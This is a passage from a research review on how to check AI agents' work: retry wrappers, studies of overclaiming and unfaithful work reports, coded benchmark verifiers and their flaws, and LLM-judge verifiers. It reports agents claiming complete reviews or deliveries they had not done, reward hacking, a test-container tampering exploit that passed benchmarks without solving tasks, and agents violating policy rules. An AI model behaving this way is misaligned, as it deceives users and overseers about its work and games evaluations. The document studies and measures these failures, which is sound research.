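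They tested the wrapper with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator that produced timeouts, delays and half-completed writes. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the agent without the wrapper succeeded in 64% of runs and duplicated an action in 72%. With the wrapper, it succeeded in all 25 runs and duplicated an action in 20%. This comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate trial suggests that most of the benefit came from reading the state. An agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for retrying alone. The tests covered only two workflows in a simulator, so none of these rates will carry over directly to real services.

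The published procedure would not have caught the forged response in the browser experiment, because it reads the state only when a response is ambiguous and accepts any response that indicates success. Catching false confirmations requires reading the state after apparent successes as well, which adds at least one read per call.

A check on a single call also covers less than a check on the whole task. In the invoice task that Mansoor and colleagues used, the postcondition compares the stored amount with the amount the agent sent, so the two match even if the agent sent the wrong amount.

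### Claims about work that the agent did not do

Agents also report how they did the work, such as which files they read, and users rely on these reports to decide what still needs attention. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with the record of each run. It defines an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. A code review that finds every defect can therefore still be an overclaim if the agent says it read files that it never opened.

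The team gave twelve models five review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service, checking mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work. Each task covered 100 to 519 files, which all fit within the model's context window. Software then checked which files the agent had touched, using a lenient test that counted a file if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. For runs with untouched files, a language model judged whether the final report disclosed the gap, left it out or claimed a complete review. The team had also planted one to four defects in each set of files.

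| What happened in the run | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files untouched and admitted this | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% misled the user, either by claiming to be complete or by not mentioning that some files were unread. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled users in different ways. Grok 4.6 made only eight explicit false claims in 100 runs but did not mention the unread files in 54. The runs that admitted leaving files unread missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

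In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, to which the main agent hands parts of its work. Requiring delegation reduced misleading reports from 46% of all runs to 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But among the reviews that still missed files, the share that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%.

These rates come from tasks that the team deliberately made long and intricate, because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. The team also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

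*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary work using SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects. It compared 435 work reports with the records of what the agent had done before writing them. In 162 reports (37%), the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim, and 100 of these reports contained more than one such claim. Some claims could not be settled from the records, so the true share may be higher.

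To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the team used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In 13% it had misreported an observation, such as a count or the outcome of a check, in 12% it had given a faulty technical explanation, and in 8% it had credited work or evidence to the wrong file, feature or version. Some claims belong to more than one group. Errors that users never noticed may be of different kinds.

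One of these sessions concerned a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project, that conflicted with newer code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which also had no effect. It then found that it had been uploading to the main project, while the pull request took its code from a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the changes there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. The agent had merged the changes and passed the tests as it first reported, but neither step showed that the changes had reached the pull request. Sorting out a false report typically took three further messages from the user, and a tenth of the cases took nine or more.

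Yang and colleagues also built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when it was given just a one-line request to look for them. The team warns that its annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

A false report can also affect later tasks if the agent keeps it. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a simulated household robot. After each task, the model wrote a report that included whether it thought it had succeeded, and the system stored the report for later tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 reported success every time, although it swapped two objects successfully in only 75.5% of 306 attempts. About 75 failures were therefore stored as successes. Adding memories had no consistent effect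 on success rates, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories were part of the reason.

### False claims and intent

These studies don't settle whether an agent is lying when it reports work it has not done. They compare the agent's claims with records, which show what was in its context but not what it believed or why it wrote what it did. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without assuming intent, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception in their agent's runs.

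Unchecked assumptions can explain many of the false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro had received a success response for the returned item and had seen nothing that contradicted it. The single-shot CAD agents had no measurements to go by. In one of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent tested a plug-in only with a stand-in for the real program, assumed the result would carry over, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung at the next attempt.

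Other claims are harder to explain this way, because the agent had already seen evidence against them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had just noted that the bore was too short. In one failed run that Kumar and colleagues examined, the agent wrote "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible" and then chose the action that reports completion. Even these cases have explanations other than deceit. In the proof-checking task, some models restated a faulty step in its correct textbook form and then certified the proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the version they were given.

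A status label can also mean something different to the agent than to the user. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), models falsely reported "COMPLETED" more often after the researchers withdrew the models' tools and reassigned responsibility for the task. The paper points out that a model may take the label to mean it has nothing left to do, even though the user's task is unfinished.

Training may encourage false claims without anyone intending it. If a grader sees only the final report, a convincing summary can receive as much reward as finished work. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a related case in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips and report the delivery accurately. In two recorded runs, a tool rejected the agent's first attempt. The agent acknowledged this in one run, but in the other it falsely told the user that it had delivered the clips. It later completed the delivery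 in both runs and received full reward each time, because the verifier checked only the end state and not the agent's report.

Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such rewards cause overclaiming, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. Without a comparison model trained the old way, it is hard to tell how much the change helped.

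## Checking results with code

A postcondition check tests a single call during the run, whereas a coded verifier usually tests the whole result after the run has ended. The verifier is a program that reads the end state, and it ignores the agent's claim of completion unless its author programmed it to read the agent's messages. A well-built verifier gives the same verdict every time on the same end state, and anyone who doubts a verdict can inspect the code. Its mistakes come mainly from what its author chose to check.

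### Four ways to check a result

Programming benchmarks mostly use hidden tests. The agent receives a software project and a description of a fault, and edits the code. The verifier then runs tests that the agent has not seen, usually ones that human developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests for features that should still work. The run passes if all the tests pass. An agent can still pass without fixing the fault if it can tamper with the program that runs the tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

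When a task changes records or files, the verifier can query the end state. For the airline refund, it would look up the payment record. Zhang and colleagues give an example of why the record should count for more than the conversation. In one banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity, which leaves an entry in the database. The researchers deleted the verification call from a correct run but left the conversation intact. One verifier still passed the run because the customer had given her date of birth in the chat. Another looked for the database entry, found none and correctly rejected the run.

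A third method compares the result with a reference, as τ-bench does with the final database. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent predicts which positions in six proteins carry a certain feature. The verifier computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the answer file and compares it with a stored one, so only an identical file passes. This works when a task has one right answer, but when several are acceptable, it rejects all but one.

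The verifier can also execute the work again. This takes longer than reading a file, but it tests whether the agent's product actually works.

### DeployBench: a log check and a fresh run

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses re-execution to check whether agents can get published research software running. The agent receives a paper, its code and a newly created Linux machine in the cloud. It must install everything that a chosen experiment from the paper needs, and it never sees the verifier. The 51 tasks cover machine learning, computer systems and scientific computing.

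After the agent stops or runs out of time, the verifier examines the machine in two layers, and a run has to pass both. The first layer, which is the same for every task, searches logs for common failures such as missing packages, failed compilation, crashes and lack of memory. If it finds none, the second layer looks for evidence that this particular experiment has run, such as output files or a working service.

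One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a new task by training relatively few parameters. The verifier runs the project's training script, cut down to 64 examples and three training steps so it finishes within minutes. The script has to run on the graphics processor without crashing and produce new, non-empty files. One of these files comes from the code that allocates the trainable parameters within the model, so its presence shows that the method's central component ran.

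An agent using GPT-5.3-Codex wrote its own test for this task. The test used a toy model and passed, so the agent reported success. When the verifier ran the real script, the script stopped because of a missing package that the toy model hadn't needed.

Across five models, 181 of 255 attempts failed. The log check detected 82 of the failures, and the task-specific check detected the other 99 (55%). In 60 of the failed attempts, the agent stopped on its own and reported success.

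Wang and colleagues guarded against both kinds of error. Re-running the experiment makes it hard for superficial work to pass. To avoid rejecting correct work, they scripted a working installation for each task, confirmed that all 51 passed, and made the verifiers look for output in more than one place. These checks show that each verifier accepts at least one correct installation, but they don't measure how often it would reject other correct installations. A pass shows that the software runs for three training steps, not that the paper's published results are right.

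### Checks that pass wrong work

A verifier can be so loose that it passes an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of these tasks ask for something that the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent looks up the booking, reads the policy and refuses. This leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing, so the verifier passes both agents.

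Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist with two main criteria. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has *outcome validity* if a pass indicates success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs covered too few cases. For example, if a function should replace negative numbers with zero and leave the rest alone, a program that always returns zero will pass when all the test inputs are negative.

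τ-bench's developer, the company Sierra, has since revised the tasks. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared the files from June 2025 with those from March 2026 and found substantive changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *PolicyBank* (2026) also points to a separate corrected version from Amazon.

Sierra's repairs fixed disputed answers, but an agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues, who cite the March 2026 release, audited 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 of the airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. In 23 of those, the verifier checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Those 23 make up 46% of the airline tasks, compared with 38% in 2025. Some of the repairs may have added to the problem. In two tasks, Sierra removed a travel certificate from the correct answer, so an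 unchanged database is now correct there too. Anyone who uses these tasks can run a do-nothing agent first and treat its score as the baseline.

Failures are harder to detect when an agent does nearly everything right. Zhang and colleagues made "near-misses" by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value. On 89 of the 146 tasks, the verifier rejected every near-miss. On another 33, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on these tasks it rejected only 53% of near-misses on average.

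Their audit found similar gaps elsewhere. On 36 of 106 programming tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE, the reference solution still received full marks after the team deleted one block of its changes. In a data-processing task from Agents' Last Exam, the verifier compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

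### Checks that reject correct work

A verifier can also be too strict, particularly if its author knows only one way of doing the task or has to guess the right answer. Writing verifiers by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write them. Each agent saw the task and its starting environment but no reference solution. The researchers' system, Veritas, gave the agent a list of the evidence that the verifier would receive, a searchable library of rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine principles for writing verifiers.

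They tested the finished verifiers on solutions whose status they already knew. The table gives the results for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks and compares Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents. A missing verdict counts as a mistake.

| Solution given to the verifier | Correct verdict | Veritas | Seven ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | 45% | 30–42% |
| Nothing done | Fail | 97% | 64–94% |
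| Shortened or damaged solution that the official tests reject | Fail | 89% | 63–91% |

Veritas's verifiers caught most of the bad work but failed to pass 18 of the 33 reference solutions. At least 11 of those 18 were rejections of correct work, because Veritas left only seven of all 189 solutions without a verdict. Its verdicts agreed more closely with the official ones on the τ-bench tasks (kappa of 0.79) than on Terminal-Bench (0.47).

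In one such case, a verifier wrongly rejected a booking for a customer with silver membership who wanted a basic-economy ticket and her full free baggage allowance. Silver members get one free bag, which the booking included. The coding agent that wrote the verifier could not see the airline's policy, so it searched the database, found no basic-economy bookings with a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero. With Veritas's aids, the same agent found a rule in the library that linked the allowance to membership, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

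On the protein task, two other agents guessed the answer and wrote verifiers that required an exact match. Both guesses were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifiers checked only the format and whether each predicted position held the right type of amino acid. They accepted the reference solution and rejected the six wrong submissions in the test, but they would also accept a wrong answer that met these conditions.

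More information doesn't necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine principles but kept the other two aids, kappa on the τ-bench tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the 0.56 that the same coding agent reached with no aids. The extra information led the agent to write more checks, which rejected more correct runs.

Human authors make the same mistake. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks that OpenAI had previously recommended. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault was that the tests covered too little and could pass incomplete work. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests demanded details that the instructions had not mentioned, or the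 instructions were incomplete or misleading. These faults tend to make reasonable solutions fail.

A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

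Sometimes the instructions allow two reasonable answers and the verifier accepts only one. Under τ-bench's airline policy, an agent may compensate a customer for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao describes a task whose reference answer originally required a $150 certificate and no change to the booking. In one run, GPT-5 took the clause literally, changing the flights before issuing a certificate for exactly $150. It scored 0 because the flights no longer matched the reference. None of the 12 runs by three models passed. Sierra later removed the certificate from this task and one other.

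Cao found such ambiguities in seven of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on these seven and 64.5% on the rest. For the other two models, the difference was only about five points. Seven tasks with four runs each are a small sample, but the strict answer key seems to affect some models much more than others.

### What application state shows and screenshots hide

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between coded verifiers and an LLM judge. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software and graphics programs. Each application has its own verifier program, which reads the application's state by the most reliable route, such as the browser's debugging interface, the database where a program stores its settings, or the saved file. A task averages about seven checks, and the agent has to pass all of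 them to solve it fully. GPT-5.4 earned 88.4% of the available marks but fully solved only 68.3% of the tasks.

The team compared the automatic verdicts on 120 completed runs with those of human annotators. The code's verdicts matched the annotators' on 113 runs (94%), and the LLM judge's matched on 95 (79%). The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the important steps, then examined screenshots from those steps and could request more.

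Many of the errors the judge missed were tiny on the screen or not on it at all. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, apply formatting to the wrong selection, or edit a field in a partly visible panel. In programs with a command line, the evidence may have scrolled out of view. The code could read the cell contents, formatting and files directly.

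The judge had much less evidence than the code, so the result does not show that code would do better if both had the same evidence. The choice of tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with at least one requirement that code could not fully check. One such requirement was that an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes.

The code was less accurate when first written. To find its mistakes, the team ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with an LLM evaluator's. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, usually at the first attempt. On the 120 runs with human labels, the code's agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, it was only about six points ahead of the LLM judge.

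### A correct end state after a bad process

Even an exact check of the end state doesn't cover how the agent got there. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct end state but breaks one of the six conditions they added to τ-bench. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. The share was 38% to 56% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 76% to 78% for Mistral-Large-3, depending on whether the tasks came from the airline or the shop.

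The violations differed between models. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds in its messages, while Kimi mostly misstated or broke the company's policy. GPT-5 sometimes promised to take an action the customer had agreed to but never made the tool call. These violations may not show up in the final database.

The effect is larger for users who need the agent to work every time. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but that share fell to 24% with the added conditions. No model had a higher share under those conditions in either set of tasks.

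A coded verifier can catch some of these violations if it reads the full run as well as the end state. It can check such things as whether the agent looked up the booking before changing it, or made a call that the task did not require. *Willful Disobedience* examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions prohibited. A program can detect this from the log without understanding the conversation. Checking whether a message describes the refund policy truthfully is much harder to code, so Cao and colleagues used a language model for that.

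Some violations, such as writing a message alongside a tool call, may do no harm, while others, such as inventing a refund amount, can cost a customer money. Cao and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule treats a slight misstatement of policy the same as a forbidden cancellation, and they suggest weighting violations by risk instead. The corrupt-success rates therefore show how often agents broke a rule, whether or not doing so caused damage.

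### Passing tests and usable work

Software developers need code that other people can read and maintain, and tests rarely check for this. In August 2025, a *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared two ways of scoring an agent's code. *Algorithmic scoring* uses tests, while in *holistic scoring* a person judges whether the project could accept the work without substantial changes.

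An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, one for each task with a usable run, and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of these four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a task from scratch.

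Four submissions are too few to support a general rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects themselves. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both problems ("PR" means pull request). Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

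The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models' scores were on average 35 points lower than under the automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

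Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, which an agent could probably correct if told. Others were more serious because the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. The tests here erred mainly by being too lenient. Among the patches that failed the tests, the maintainers found a valid solution for only one of 27 issues.

The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, whereas a human developer normally would. The newest models in the study date from the second half of 2025, and later ones may write code that maintainers accept more often. METR's evidence that the gap was widening over time was weak, and it disappeared when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

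### Questions that code leaves open

METR's maintainers were partly judging open-ended quality. Code can check that documentation exists and has an entry for every function, but it can't reliably determine whether a newcomer would understand the explanations. Tasks whose success depends on appearance, such as the diagrams that Wei and colleagues left out, have a similar problem. A language model or a person has to judge these requirements.

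Unstated requirements cause a different problem, because a verifier can test only the requirements its author thought of, and the author may misjudge which of them the agent could reasonably have known. Unusable work can pass if the verifier omits an unstated requirement, such as the readable code that METR's maintainers expected. If the verifier includes one, as many tests in SWE-bench Pro do, it may reject work that followed the instructions. More testing does not resolve this, because someone has to decide what the agent should have known and then put it in the instructions.

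The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. τ-bench's airline policy prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but allows any passenger to upgrade to a better cabin. It does not say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flights. Cao found that Sierra's revised benchmark accepts this route in one task and rejects it in another. Sierra did this without changing the policy, by having one simulated customer ask for the upgrade and the other refuse it. Code can check each task's expected answer perfectly, but it cannot determine what the airline should allow. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy saying that the agent should not suggest an upgrade for this purpose unless the customer asks for it. That would cover future tasks too, but only the airline has the authority to adopt it.

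A proof checker is the strictest kind of coded verifier. Programs such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, so they can establish that a program has a stated property for all possible inputs, whereas tests try only some. The guarantee still covers only the stated property. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts a list, and the specification says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. To rule this program out, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

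## How an LLM verifier reaches a verdict

Coded checks are hard to write for many tasks on live websites, because the right answer changes from day to day and outsiders cannot query the site's database. An LLM verifier can instead judge the agent's work from the task description and a record of the run. The simplest verifiers produce a verdict in a single model call. Others work in steps. They read the task and its requirements, choose evidence from the run, write criteria, score each criterion and combine the scores into a verdict. The order of these steps varies, and each can introduce errors.

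### Two early verifiers for web tasks

The WebVoyager tasks came with a verifier that calls a model once per attempt. *WebVoyager* (2024) gave GPT-4V, which can read images, the task, the agent's responses and the last few screenshots, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. GPT-4V has since been retired, so *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o, shows it the last 15 screenshots and averages three runs of the verifier. Dropping the earlier screenshots keeps the prompt short but can hide an early mistake, such as a search filter that the agent never set.

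Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built WebJudge to take earlier screenshots into account without showing a model every screenshot at once. A model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Finally, it judges whether the agent succeeded, using the key points, the most relevant screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer, partly because some agents do not give one and partly because false claims in the answer made the verdicts worse.

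WebJudge agreed with people on about 85% of runs on Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues' set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar verifier running on the open model Qwen3.5-27B agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86%), wrongly passing 7 and wrongly rejecting 14. The paper's false positive figure of 4.7% is a share of all 150 runs, not of the wrong results alone.

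A verifier that ignores the agent's final answer can misjudge a run when the answer is what the user asked for. In one run from the study by Rosset and colleagues, the agent had to list the neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn on a transport authority's website. It opened the right page and extracted the names of the maps, so the run looks successful from the screenshots alone, but the agent never gave the user the list.

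The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, the Universal Verifier, does read the answer, but checks it against the screenshots.

| | WebVoyager's verifier | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The task as written | Key points drawn from the task | A rubric with points for each criterion |
| Screenshots | The last ones, up to a limit | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
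| List of actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's final answer | Yes | No | Yes |

### The Universal Verifier step by step

The process starts with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. A model writes it from the task alone, before seeing the run. In early versions, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent happened to meet.

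Models also add requirements that the user never stated. One task asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs by the performing artists on Spotify. An early rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. The final instructions tell the model to include only what the task requires. Rosset and colleagues roughly estimate that better rubrics account for half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with people.

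A rubric written from the task alone may not reflect how the application works. A request to save a note, for example, doesn't specify where the app keeps its notes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has its verifier inspect the device or the recording before writing a rubric. The verifier could then turn whatever it finds into a requirement, so *VeriCUA* allows a mandatory criterion only if the instruction justifies it. If the verifier finds a folder of notes, it can look there for evidence, but it can't fail the agent for saving the note somewhere else.

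The Universal Verifier's criteria also have to be independent, so that the agent does not lose points more than once for the same mistake. In one task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, but it could still earn the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria apply only if the website turns out to offer what the user wants. The verifier leaves out those that don't apply when it calculates the *process score*, which measures how well the agent carried out the work:

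process score = points earned on applicable criteria / maximum points on applicable criteria

In one task, an agent has to find the cost of choosing a window seat on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi and back on given dates. If there are no such flights, it should say so.

| Criterion | Earned | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the right flights on both dates | 2 | 2 |
| Find out whether direct flights exist each way | 7 | 7 |
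| Report the price of a window seat (applies only if direct flights exist) | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

Direct flights existed, so all three criteria applied and the score was 10/13, or 0.77. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as success when they need a yes or no, so this run narrowly fails. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would have been left out of both sums, and full marks on the other two would have given 9/9. Without that rule, the score would have been 9/13, and the run would have failed for not reporting a price that did not exist.

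Once the rubric is written, the verifier rates every screenshot from the run against every criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each one. An important screenshot is easy to miss in a prompt that includes them all, and may be left out if the prompt includes only the last few. In one task, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon. The best evidence for the choice of product was the tenth of 14 screenshots, and the best evidence for the purchase was the last.

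The verifier then scores the rubric twice, once from the text record of the agent's actions and once with the selected screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a claim the agent had no basis for. The screenshots take precedence over anything the agent says. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard measure by 6.2%, when the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. The verifier penalises claims that contradict the screenshots, unsupported claims, and conclusions the agent reached without visiting a page it needed. It accepts some conclusions based on missing information. For example, if no page of a restaurant's website shows a way to book, the agent may report that online booking is unavailable.

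No rubric can list every unrequested action an agent might take, so the verifier checks separately for side effects. For example, one user only wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops, but the agent put the part in the shopping basket. A side effect like this lowers the process score somewhat and almost always makes the outcome a failure.

The *outcome verdict* is a separate yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It can still be yes if the agent rounds $5.95 to $6, but not if it adds a warranty the user didn't request. The process score and the outcome verdict differ mainly when a website blocks the agent. An agent that reaches a login page, has no password and reports this can get full process marks, but the outcome is a failure because the user still doesn't have what they asked for. If the agent finds the same information elsewhere, the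 outcome is a success. With a single score, the verifier would have to either mark the agent down for the login wall or report the unfinished task as done.

This process takes many more model calls than asking for a verdict directly. For a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier made 65 calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots.

### Accuracy and the effect of a newer model

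Rosset and colleagues tested the three verifiers on runs by the small browser agent Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, and contractors labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The team tested the older verifiers both with their usual models and with GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier. The table compares the verifiers' outcome verdicts with the human labels.

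| Verifier and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa, 106 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
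| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. GPT-5.2 made the older verifiers stricter, so they passed fewer wrong results but rejected more correct ones. On the 140 runs, this lowered WebJudge's kappa.

WebVoyager's verifier did much better in its original validation, where it agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks (a kappa of 0.70). That validation used different agents, different tasks and a different verifier model. A verifier's published accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how accurately it will judge a new agent's work.

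Rosset and colleagues' pipeline gets its advantage from both its design and the newer model, although they credit only the design. On the 140 runs, it reached a kappa of 0.53 even when it ran entirely on GPT-4o, against 0.31 for WebVoyager's verifier with the same model. But with GPT-4o it also passed 36% of the wrong results, so its near-zero false positive rate depends on GPT-5.2 as well. On the 106 runs, the newer model alone closed about half of the gap in kappa between WebVoyager's verifier and theirs.

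The figures for the 140 runs are probably too favourable, because the team developed the verifier on those runs. Over three weeks and 32 experiments, the first author revised prompts and code and measured the verifier's agreement with the runs' labels. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. Some of the variation is noise, since identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

The 106 runs come from a different benchmark, but the annotators gave the labels in the table after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning, so those labels are not independent of it. Against the labels they gave beforehand, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted. The annotators' agreement with each other at that stage was 0.57. So the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for labels it had influenced. Some of that influence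 was useful, because it led annotators to notice real failures they had missed. The comparison with WebJudge and WebVoyager's verifier is also biased in this verifier's favor, because the annotators did not see the other two verifiers' verdicts.

The published rates imply that, even by these labels, only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes. The verifier passed about 12 of those and about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of its passes were wrong even though its false positive rate was only 8%.

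The verifier's main weakness is that it rejects about a third of real successes on both sets. During development, it often failed runs over trivial points, such as an agent's unsupported assumption that most Coursera courses are free. The first author added a rule to separate minor faults from critical ones, which helped. Later, the team let the coding agent Claude Code continue the tuning. Its most useful change was to show the rubric score to the model that gives the outcome verdict. That model must now name a specific critical problem to fail a run that has earned at least 95% of the points.

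How much this strictness matters depends on how the verdicts are used. If a developer uses them to select training examples, each wrong rejection loses one example, while a wrong pass trains the agent on a mistake. In a reported success rate, wrong rejections lower the figure and wrong passes raise it. On the 140 runs, wrong rejections outnumbered wrong passes, so the rate came out too low, but on the 106 runs the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. The balance between them can be adjusted. With GPT-5.1 scoring the rubrics that GPT-5.2 had written, the verifier rejected 14% of the successes in the 140 runs and passed 12% of the failures, for a kappa of 0.74.

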